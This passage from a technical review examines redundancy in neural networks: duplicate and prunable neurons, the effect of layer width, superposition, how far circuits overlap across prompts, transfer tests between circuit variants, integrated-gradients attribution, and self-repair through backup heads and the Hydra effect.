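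d90 counts the numbers needed to describe a change to a network. The rest of the network keeps working as before, so a small d90 does not show that nearly all of a model's parameters are redundant. The digit classifier of Li and colleagues takes up 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793 when stored as 750 trained numbers and the random seeds for θ₀ and P. But running it still requires rebuilding all 199,210 weights, and Li and colleagues note that their method makes the network no faster. In Qwen, the 13 numbers adjust seven matrices in each of 28 layers, so each number adjusts about 15 matrices.

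The toy problem shows that a problem can have many solutions even when no number within a given solution is redundant. Its solutions form a 990-dimensional set, but each one is a list of 1,000 numbers that may all be different. Replacing any nonzero number with zero, while the others stay fixed, breaks one of the ten sums.

Conversely, a network can be full of duplicates without having a lower d90. Replacing every neuron in a model with two identical ones, each with half the original output vector, leaves the model's function unchanged, and the model presumably still needs about as many trained numbers to learn a new task. In the RoBERTa experiment by Aghajanyan and colleagues, d90 fell during pretraining while the number of neurons stayed the same, because the weights came to contain more useful preparation for the new task. The researchers didn't measure whether the neurons became more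 or less alike.

Some studies use "intrinsic dimension" to mean the number of coordinates needed to describe a layer's activations on many inputs, which is closer to the redundancy of neurons. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) explains the difference for a related measure, which it calculates from the hidden states of a single run, without any training. If a dozen coordinates can describe the activations of 512 neurons, the neurons can't be varying independently, but no two of them have to be alike, because each may be a different combination of the dozen.

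The dimension of a layer's activations can also be far lower than the number of neurons the network needs. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) estimated a dimension of 12 for the activations of an image classifier's last hidden layer, which had 512 neurons, but found that it took about 100 of those neurons to replace the whole layer.

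### What happens when a layer gets wider

The clearest experiments on width use image classifiers. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the diffuse redundancy mentioned earlier in a ResNet50 network pretrained on the million-image ImageNet collection. The experiment picked neurons at random from the 2,048 in the network's last hidden layer. With 20% of them, a probe for the ten categories of CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes, cats, ships and so on) came within 5% of its accuracy with the full layer.

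To explain this redundancy, Nanda and colleagues compared random neurons with the layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Once k exceeded about 20% of the layer's neurons, a probe trained on k random neurons performed nearly as well as one trained on the top k principal components. Most of the variation lies along relatively few directions, so a large enough random set of neurons captures nearly all of it, even if the neurons are not copies of one another.

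The researchers then trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers. Redundancy fell as the layer shrank, and with only eight neurons the probe needed more than 90% of them, effectively all eight. A simple explanation would be that a given task takes a roughly fixed number of neurons, so a wider layer has more left over. Their results for six standard networks, with final layers of 384 to 4,096 neurons, partly support this. The networks needed about 100 to 205 neurons each to keep 90% of their full accuracy on CIFAR-10, though their widths differ more than tenfold. For recognizing 102 kinds of flowers, however, the range was about 190 to 1,640. Width is therefore only part of the explanation, and the pretraining data and objective also made a large difference.

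Discarding neurons had a cost that average accuracy conceals. Where accuracy dropped, a few categories took most of the loss.

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) varied the width of whole networks from a quarter of the standard width to four times the standard width. They counted two kinds of frivolous unit, prunable and redundant. Prunable units can be removed at random while leaving 80% of the network's answers unchanged, so they are dispensable in the sense used here. Redundant units have activations that are approximately weighted sums of the activations of other units in the layer. In all but two of their comparisons, doubling the width more than doubled the number of frivolous units, so their share rose. The number of other units also rose, but more slowly.

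Casper and colleagues also show why it makes sense to count redundant and prunable neurons separately. Suppose a layer has two identical neurons with output weights of 5 and −4. Together they contribute 5 − 4 = 1 times their activation. Deleting the first changes this multiple to −4, and deleting the second changes it to 5, so neither neuron is prunable even though both are redundant. A neuron that resembles no other but has an output weight of zero is prunable without being redundant. In the experiments, changing only the variance of the random starting weights changed whether networks developed more redundant neurons or more prunable ones.

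Doimo and colleagues used a much stricter test. They kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and measured the network's accuracy without retraining. In wide classifiers for small images, a large enough group still classified the training images almost perfectly. It could also predict the activations of the entire layer, apart from small errors that looked like independent noise. They call such a group a clone. A clone needed about 100 of 512 neurons for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, so each layer contained about five clones. Beyond a critical width, further widening created more clones instead of new features. The network's remaining error then shrank in proportion to 1/√(number of neurons), just as the error of an average shrinks with more measurements.

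Clones appeared only when Doimo and colleagues trained with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and continued until the network made no mistakes on its training data. Widening only the last layer of a network that was otherwise too narrow did not produce redundancy. They found no clones on ImageNet, where even their largest ResNet50 misclassified about 8% of the training images. Half of that network's 8,192 final neurons could not replace the whole layer.

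Nanda and colleagues found that a fifth of ResNet50's final neurons was nearly enough, while Doimo and colleagues found that half of a layer four times as wide was not. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Telling ten kinds of object apart requires a small part of what the network learned from ImageNet, but ImageNet itself has a thousand categories and was difficult even for the widest version. Predicting text is more like the ImageNet case. Language models don't reach zero error in training, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If clones require zero training error in language models, as Doimo and colleagues found for image models, then language models should not form clones in the strict sense, even if a narrow test can do without most of their neurons.

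### Width in language models

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, studied how MLP blocks of different widths use the space available to them, in models from the LLaMA, GPT-2 and nGPT families. They measured how many directions the activations occupy in two ways. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, then

hard rank = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

soft rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

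The hard and soft ranks both equal N if the variance is spread evenly over N directions, but the strongest directions dominate the hard rank. For example, if one direction holds half of the variance and 10,000 others share the rest equally, the hard rank is about 4 and the soft rank is 200.

Jha and Reagen found that the soft rank grows with width according to an almost perfect power law, while the hard rank grows more slowly than width and rather erratically. Widening an MLP block therefore seems to add mostly weak directions. Jha and Reagen describe much of the space in wide blocks as under-utilized. But a direction can be weak either because the model hardly uses it or because it encodes something rare. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens contributes very little variance, even if it is vital when it occurs.

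The duplicate counts described earlier don't show a steady increase with size either. Gurnee and colleagues found more neurons with similar weights in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large. Duplication may fall with size, or GPT-2 small may be unusual. The second explanation fits Pythia-160M, which is close to GPT-2 small in size but resembles GPT-2 medium in how well its neurons match across seeds. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open until someone trains larger models from several random seeds.

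### Why training might produce copies

Gurnee and colleagues list five possible reasons why models have near-duplicate neurons, even though these seem wasteful. Weight decay might favour them. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might make spares useful. Some duplicates might be left over from earlier in training. The neurons might also respond differently to rare inputs, or they might have independent errors that average out.

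The weight-decay explanation is easiest to assess with an illustrative case. Take a neuron with one input weight a and one output weight b, and suppose that weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Splitting it into k copies, each with input weight a and output weight b/k, leaves the output unchanged. The penalty becomes

k × a² + k × (b/k)² = k·a² + b²/k

With a = 1 and b = 4, the penalty is 17 for one neuron, 10 for two copies and 8 for four. Copying pays because the penalty on one large weight exceeds the penalty on several small ones. (It stops paying after four. Eight copies cost 10 again.)

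A ReLU neuron can achieve the same reduction in penalty without copies. Doubling its input weight doubles its output, so a neuron with a = 2 and b = 2 has the same output as the original, with a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. Splitting this balanced neuron into two copies with all weights equal to √2 leaves the total penalty at 8, so weight decay alone favors neither one neuron nor several. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, for which the rescaling isn't exact, so the explanation could still partly apply to the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

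By the same reasoning, weight decay favours fewer neurons in most recent models, which use gated neurons. A gated neuron can balance its input weight w against its output weight v, as a ReLU neuron does, but its gate weight u has to keep its size because it passes through the nonlinear function. Every copy therefore needs a full-sized gate. If w × v = 4 and u = 1, the lowest penalty for k copies is k + 8, which is 9 for one neuron, 10 for two and 12 for four. This is only a rough guide, because real training balances weight decay against many other pressures, but it gives no reason to expect copies in a model such as Llama or Qwen.

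Experiments on weight decay also gave different results. Doimo and colleagues found no clones in networks trained without it, while Casper and colleagues found that weight decay and dropout each had only a modest effect on what they call frivolous units. These results may be compatible, since training without weight decay could eliminate the clear-cut independence that defines a clone and still leave many neurons the network doesn't need.

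Dropout is a weak explanation for redundancy in GPT-2, because these models apply it to the output of the MLP block and not to the neurons themselves. Nanda and colleagues trained image classifiers with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and saw almost no change in diffuse redundancy. Penalizing correlations between neurons also made little difference. They suspect that diffuse redundancy is unavoidable in a wide enough layer.

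The universal neurons, among which Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates, tend to have unusually large weights, and the neurons for the start-of-text token have some of the largest in the model. This also counts against the idea that duplicates are leftovers, because weight decay should gradually shrink the weights of a neuron that is no longer useful. Something in training presumably keeps these weights large.

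The remaining explanations are averaging and differences on rare inputs. Gurnee and colleagues also think these are more likely, because few of the duplicates match in their weights. Averaging k estimates with independent errors divides the variance of the error by k, but averaging exact copies doesn't reduce it, because they all make the same error. If averaging is the explanation, the neurons should therefore be similar but not identical. Gurnee and colleagues also point to groups of late-layer neurons that all affect the same kind of token. For example, several raise the probability that the next token is a year, and others lower it. They suggest that such groups combine imperfect estimates into a better calibrated one, but they didn't test whether the errors are independent.

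### How capacity can be scarce and spare at once

Superposition seems to contradict this, because a network that has to pack more features into its activations than it has dimensions should have no room for duplicates. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this shortage of dimensions is a major reason larger language models perform better.

Liu and colleagues studied a toy model that compresses n features into m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them. Some features occur more often than others. The strength of weight decay controlled how many features the model represented. Under strong decay, it represented only the most common ones, and its error was roughly the total frequency of the features it dropped. It represented all of them under weak or negative decay, but their vectors overlapped, so the error came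 from interference, in which one feature partly activates the representation of another.

When many more than m vectors of length 1 share a space of m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about 1/√m. The error from this interference depends on the square of the overlap, so it scales as 1/m. Doubling the width halves the error, for a wide range of feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and a loss that falls with width at about this rate. This agreement supports their account but does not prove it, because other theories also predict that loss falls as a power of model size.

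If they are right, width is never wasted, which seems to contradict what Li and colleagues found for digits. The difference between the tasks explains much of the conflict. Classifying 90% of digits correctly is a fixed goal, and a network that can reach it doesn't need more weights. Predicting all kinds of text has no such saturation point, at least at the sizes tried so far. Much of a language model can therefore be unnecessary for any one task even if the model as a whole has too little capacity.

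The shortage of dimensions and the surplus of neurons may also be in different parts of the model. Liu and colleagues study the width of the vectors that represent tokens, which corresponds to the width of the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, or 112 per dimension. The compressed layer in the toy model has no nonlinearity, so it has no neurons in the strict sense and can't show whether a model would duplicate them. Crowding in the stream might even encourage near-duplicate neurons. A neuron that reads a feature from a crowded stream also picks up interference from other features. A second neuron with a slightly different input vector would pick up different interference, so the two together would give a cleaner reading. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

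Even if neurons are scarce, a model may do better to use several for a common feature than to use one of them for a rare feature. Suppose that missing a feature altogether adds a loss of 1 each time it occurs, and that reading a common feature with one neuron leaves a loss of 0.1. If the feature occurs in one token in 100, a second neuron with an independent error halves that loss and saves 0.05 × 1/100 = 0.0005 per token. Using that neuron for a new feature that occurs in one token in 100,000 saves at most 0.00001, a fiftieth as much. These numbers are invented, but the advantage of duplicating common features fits the observation by Gurnee and colleagues that near-duplicate neurons often respond to particular words, letters or the start of a text. As a model grows and reads its common features accurately enough, an additional neuron reduces the loss more by reading a rare feature, so duplication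 could level off or decline while the number of neurons keeps rising.

No experiment so far can confirm that prediction for large models. The networks that Li and colleagues compared had fewer than a million weights, and the controlled experiments on width used image classifiers. For language models, the trend in trainable numbers extends to about 8 billion parameters, but it isn't a count of neurons. The comparison of duplicates by weight covers three models with about 120 to 360 million parameters. A proper test of size would require several language models that differ only in width, each trained on the same text from more than one seed and measured for correlation and ablation in the same way.

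## Whether different inputs use different neurons for the same function

The counts so far cover a whole body of text or a whole task, so they don't show whether a model uses the same neurons every time it does the task. When a model adds 47 and 63 and then 21 and 35, it may use one set of neurons for both sums or a different set for each. Two different sets are redundant if either could have handled both sums, but not if each can handle only its own, however little they overlap.

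### How much circuits overlap between prompts

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this overlap in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. Three of their six tasks have short artificial prompts: two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and sentences like the earlier one in which John gives a bottle of milk to Mary. The other three are multiple-choice: questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions (ARC).

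For each task they took 1,000 prompts and paired each one with a corrupted version that has the same format but a different answer. In the sentence task they swapped the two names, and in the multiple-choice tasks they reordered the options. They then scored every unit with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates the effect of patching without a separate run for each unit:

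score = (a′ − a) × mean of ∂L/∂a

Here a and a′ are the unit's activations on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and L is the log-probability of the correct answer. The mean covers five points on the path between the two prompts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a neuron gets a high score on a simpler measure of this type only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the prediction is sensitive to that difference. Like patching, such a measure misses neurons that do the same work on both prompts.

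The top K% of units form the circuit for that prompt. Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, of which these models have 234 to 1,188, and separately from individual MLP neurons, of which they have about 229,000 to 350,000. For each task they also defined a consensus circuit S, which contains every unit that appears in at least P% of the task's prompt circuits. If Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, then

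Reuse@P = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If four prompts have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, E, F} and {A, G, H}, the consensus circuit at P = 50% is {A, B}, because A appears in all four circuits and B in two. It covers two thirds of each of the first two circuits and one third of each of the other two, which averages to a Reuse@50 of 50%. At P = 75%, only A remains in the consensus circuit, and reuse falls to 33%.

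With K at 10% and P at 50%, Li and Subramani found median reuse of 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. Neuron reuse fell below 2% at P = 75% and was practically zero at 85%. A second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), gave medians of 78.4% for heads and MLP blocks and 4.5% for neurons at P = 50%.

The figure for heads and blocks is high partly because there are few of them. A circuit in Gemma 2 2B has 24 units, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two circuits are almost certain to overlap. Each block contains 9,216 neurons, so two prompts could depend on the same block but have no important neurons in common.

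The low figure for neurons, 3.9%, may exaggerate how much prompts differ. Reuse@50 counts only neurons that appear in at least 50% of the prompts' circuits, so two circuits can share more than 3.9% of their neurons. For example, if each of 1,000 prompts had a circuit made up of a random 40% of one fixed pool of neurons, any two circuits would share about 40% of their neurons. But each neuron would appear in only about 400 circuits, so Reuse@50 would be zero.

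Low-ranked neurons may also contribute to the low overlap, but they can explain only part of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, a circuit with 10% of the neurons contains about 22,900, and many of these may contribute so little that their ranking is close to arbitrary. If that were the whole explanation, smaller circuits should overlap much more. A consensus circuit can't cover more neurons than it contains, so its size sets an upper limit on reuse. For addition in this model, the limit on Reuse@50 rises from 4% to 13% when K falls from 10% to 1%. For the colour questions it falls from 30% to 24%, and for the hard science questions it stays at about 1%.

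Few neurons recur, but those that do are important. Li and Subramani set each task's consensus neurons to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with that from zeroing a random set of the same size. On average, zeroing the consensus neurons removed an extra 49% of the model's original accuracy. These neurons were also fairly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own consensus neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's did, while for heads and blocks the difference was only 0.7 points. Different tasks shared almost no consensus neurons, except for the two sets of science questions. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

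Li and Subramani also followed reuse through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints. They used heads and blocks, 500 prompts per task and a stricter threshold of 95%. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. From then until the main training phase ended at about 4 trillion tokens, reuse was at most 26% on any task. The model may develop more varied ways of doing a task as it learns, but for most of the main phase its accuracy was close to chance on addition, the science questions and the colour questions, so the circuits for these tasks describe how it guessed. In a final phase on curated text, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38% to 98% and their reuse rose to at least 30%, while reuse on the sentence task fell to 7%.

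### Why so few neurons recur

Low reuse of neurons across inputs would be a sign of redundancy if the neurons are interchangeable. The model might have several neurons for the same function, and incidental details of the prompt might determine which respond most strongly. The near-duplicate neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 could behave this way.

The neurons may instead handle content specific to each input. There is no reason to expect a neuron that responds to the digits in 47 + 63 to matter for 21 + 35. Such neurons score higher because the scoring method measures how much activations differ between a prompt and its corrupted version. When the corrupted version swaps two names, some of the neurons whose activations change are probably tied to those particular names.

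The sentence task provides some evidence for this. Removing its consensus neurons left accuracy unchanged, so whatever selects the correct name must lie outside them or have substitutes. Li and Subramani found the same with learned features instead of neurons in Gemma 2 2B. But removing each prompt's own top features sharply reduced the probability of the correct name. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features selecting the name differ from prompt to prompt.

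Low reuse could also come from noisy attribution, with scores that pick the wrong neurons. For the same model and task, the consensus neurons under EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of only 0.16, which for two sets of equal size means sharing about 28% of their members. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods on MLP neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already found to help compute the answers to certain tasks. Some methods ranked these neurons very highly, while others did no better than chance. One method went from chance to among the best when the researchers changed a single numerical setting in its training.

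But redundancy could explain some of the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP, even if both methods are accurate. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to estimate the effect of noising and RelP to estimate the effect of denoising, and denoising reveals redundant neurons that noising misses.

Three tests would help to separate these explanations:

- **Score the same prompt twice, with different corrupted versions.** If the two circuits for "47 + 63" share only 30% of their neurons, a 30% overlap between two different sums says nothing about how the model treats them.
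- **Vary content and wording separately.** "47 + 63 =" and "What is 47 plus 63?" have the same content, while "47 + 63 =" and "21 + 35 =" have the same wording. If content determines which neurons matter, the first pair should share many more of them. If interchangeable neurons are the reason for low reuse, overlap should often be low even for the first pair, after allowing for noise.
- **Exchange the neurons.** On 21 + 35, remove the neurons that only this sum's circuit contains and keep those that only the circuit for 47 + 63 contains. Interchangeable neurons would still produce the right answer. If the answer survives, however, a control with random neurons in place of the kept ones is necessary, because the removed neurons may never have mattered.

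Li and Subramani's results don't include this combination of tests. The closest experiments exchange larger parts of the model.

### Circuits that differ but transfer

In a transfer test, researchers find a circuit on one kind of input, then run the model on another kind with everything outside that circuit ablated. If the model still answers correctly, the circuit is sufficient for both. Two studies from 2026 used this test and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Both define a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, rather than a set of neurons.

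In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models a copying task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one band, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh sets of prompts for each condition. This gave 75 circuits, one for each combination of model, condition and prompt set. They found each circuit with an algorithm called ACDC, which removes the connections that have little effect on the model's output.

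Most of the difference between circuits for rare and common words in Pythia-1.4B appeared even when word frequency stayed the same. Circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits found on different prompts from the same band.

To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a core of connections that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. They added the connections that it had selected for one band only, and calculated

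transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the band itself

In Pythia-1.4B the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the band itself and 73.3 on the others, so the efficiency was 97%. The lowest efficiency, 81%, came from the 70-million-parameter model, which often failed the task even when intact. Adding the same number of random connections gained at most 3 points. Connections labelled as specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones. In the four larger models, the connections that ACDC had selected in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

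They also ran an interchange test, a form of activation patching between two prompts with their own correct answers. They copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into the run on another and checked whether the model produced the first prompt's target word. The four larger models did so in at least 94% of cases, and whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band made almost no difference. The test worked best near the top of the network, at layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. The stream may already contain the answer by then, so the result shows that the last layers read answers to rare-word and common-word prompts in the same way, but not that the same components computed those answers.

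### The positive control

A test that finds no separate mechanisms is convincing only if it can detect them when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two known ways to reach an answer. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not recall from the table, while removing the MLP blocks above that layer damaged recall but not copying.

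The researchers then applied their usual procedure to the six models. Circuits for the two routes had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same route. Transfer efficiency was about −0.06, so the connections specific to one route didn't help with the other. The procedure can thus detect separate mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The control doesn't test whether the procedure can distinguish two groups of neurons inside the same MLP block, which would be much harder.

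The transfer result held on a second task, subject-verb agreement, with efficiencies of 94% to 99% across the bands that the researchers could match for word length.

### Circuits that fail on variants of the same task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for instance with three people instead of two, a passive sentence instead of an active one, or single letters instead of names. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing the top 5% of connections. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on a second variant and compared it with the faithfulness of the second variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as failed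 if the shortfall was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One of the largest drops in faithfulness was on prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about one of the boxes. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

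Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit can be faithful to a whole dataset without representing a single mechanism. In Llama, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on arithmetic. But a single circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit could easily mistake it for one mechanism.

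### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers varied different things. Changing word frequency leaves the rule and prompt layout unchanged, whereas a question about the eighth object may require steps that a question about the first doesn't. The results agree where the tasks are similar. One of Rai and colleagues' four tasks is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

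The studies also define success differently. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, while circuits found on the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might well have counted this as transfer in one direction only. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the connections in the others. Some of the 86 one-way pairs may have a similar explanation. In Llama, for example, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the other way round. The model may use the same mechanism for both and need extra parts for the longer sum.

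The search methods also differ. When Bayat Makou and colleagues limited EAP-IG to as many connections as ACDC had kept, its circuits recovered at most about 15% of the original accuracy in all but the smallest model. An incomplete circuit might fail on a new variant because it leaves out connections that every variant needs. However, larger EAP-IG circuits that performed the copying task were still at most about 5 points more accurate on their own band than on others, so the search method probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

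The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task. Rai and colleagues also clustered the prompts by their attribution scores, without using the variant labels, and the clusters largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs. Random errors in the scores would not produce this separation. But these pairs are evidence against interchangeability, since neither circuit could replace the other.

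The copying experiments come closer to showing that components are interchangeable, though the circuits found may vary because of the search method rather than the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of this variation. ACDC may give unstable results, many different small circuits may pass the same test, or the model may have several independent pathways. Their results support the first two. They consider the third possible but unproven, because testing it would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

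### How far the evidence extends to neurons

A connection from an MLP block carries the combined output of all the block's neurons. Whether two circuits have the same connections therefore doesn't determine whether they depend on the same neurons. The high transfer efficiency in Pythia is compatible with rare and common words using either the same MLP neurons or different ones.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) studies models that accept both images and text, and compares the circuits they use to do the same task in each form. These circuits include individual MLP neurons as well as attention heads. According to Rai and colleagues, the paper found largely separate circuits with fairly similar functions. This shows that different neurons can serve a similar function on different inputs. They would be interchangeable only if the neurons used for text could also serve that function on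 images.

The evidence therefore supports only part of the claim that different inputs recruit interchangeable neurons. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, the neurons with the highest attribution scores clearly vary from prompt to prompt, although nobody knows how much of this variation is measurement error. The idea that these neurons could replace one another is still a hypothesis. The variation can be explained at least as well by neurons representing content specific to each input, and the results on the sentence task favour this explanation if the feature analysis is reliable. A direct test would have to find neurons that can substitute for each other on a single input, as would any demonstration of alternative sufficient sets. Li and Subramani say the pattern may persist or disappear in larger models, so applying it to the largest ones is extrapolation.

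## Why removing one component can hide its role

Removing components one at a time can miss those that have substitutes, as Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit showed. Two examples small enough to work out by hand show how this happens and why some attribution scores also miss such components.

### Two copies

Suppose two neurons with activations h₁ and h₂ feed an output that levels off at 3:

output = min(3, h₁ + h₂)

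On an input where both activations are 3, their sum is 6 and the output is 3. Setting either h₁ or h₂ to zero leaves a sum of 3, and the output is still 3. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. Each neuron looks useless when only that neuron is removed, although the two together produce the entire output.

Activation times gradient gives the same wrong answer. At a sum of 6, a small change in h₁ doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is 0 and each neuron scores 3 × 0 = 0.

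Integrated gradients does better, because it also takes account of smaller activations. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of unit i as

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hᵢ (b + α(h − b)) dα

Here F is the output as a function of the activations h, b is a baseline (zero in this example), and α runs from 0 to 1 along a straight line from the baseline to the actual activations. At each α, both neurons have the value 3α, so their sum is 6α. The gradient is 1 until the sum reaches 3, at α = ½, and 0 after that. Its average is ½, so each neuron scores 3 × ½ = 1.5. The scores add up to 3, the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. This property is called completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 points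 are enough to come within 5% of the integral.

The equal split depends on the path. If h₁ rises to 3 first and h₂ follows, h₁ gets all the credit and h₂ gets none, though the scores still add up to 3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that the axioms used to justify the straight line single it out only after one has fixed the class of methods and the path in advance. The scores also depend on the baseline. If both activations start at 2, their sum is already 4, the gradient is 0 along the whole path, and both neurons score 0. A researcher who uses average activations as the baseline could therefore miss the copies again.

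The formula also requires the gradient to exist along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that networks with ReLU or max functions don't guarantee this. In this example, the gradient is undefined at only one point on the path, which doesn't affect the integral. If the output were instead the larger of h₁ and h₂, the gradient would be undefined along the whole path, because h₁ = h₂ at every point on it.

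### A backup

Now suppose that the second neuron responds to the first:

h₂ = max(0, 3 − h₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

When h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the output is 3. Setting h₁ to zero raises h₂ to 3, and the output stays at 3.

The *total effect* of h₁ is the change in the output when we remove h₁ and let everything downstream adjust, which is 0 here. The *direct effect* is the change when we remove h₁ but keep every other unit at its normal value. With h₂ held at 0, removing h₁ lowers the output from 3 to 0, so the direct effect is 3.

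Integrated gradients through the whole system gives h₁ a score of 0. As h₁ rises from 0 to 3, h₂ falls by the same amount, so the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0 at every point along the path. Completeness requires this score because the output is 3 at both ends of the path.

Measuring the direct effect identifies h₁ but not h₂, because h₂ contributes nothing in the intact system. Removing h₂ alone changes nothing either. The loss appears only when a researcher removes h₁ and holds h₂ at zero.

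The copies and the backup give the same ablation results. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, and removing both causes a loss of 3. To tell them apart, one has to record h₂ while removing h₁. A copy stays at 3, while a backup rises from 0 to 3.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known backups in a language model are attention heads in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. Heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output, while negative name movers make that name less likely. Backup name movers don't normally copy the name, but start to when researchers knock out the name movers.

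In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which was 2.57 in the intact model. The three name movers contribute 2.52 to it directly, yet removing all three lowered it by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67).

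The known backups account for only about half of the compensation from heads. After the removal, their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, while the contribution of the model's other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.17. Some of that second gain presumably came from the negative name movers, which have less to counteract once the name movers are gone.

### The Hydra effect

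Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation, because a network that loses random parts during training might learn to keep backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout isn't necessary, since they found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it.

McGrath and colleagues' method relies on the residual stream being a sum. Converting the stream into logits is linear if the final normalization factor is held fixed, so each layer contributes separately to the logit of the most likely token. That contribution is approximately the layer's direct effect. To measure the total effect, they replaced a layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the rest of the model run. They did this on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays.

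"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that, for most layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. This is surprising because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20. The paper names this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, but notes that sometimes only one layer compensates and that the compensation is usually incomplete.

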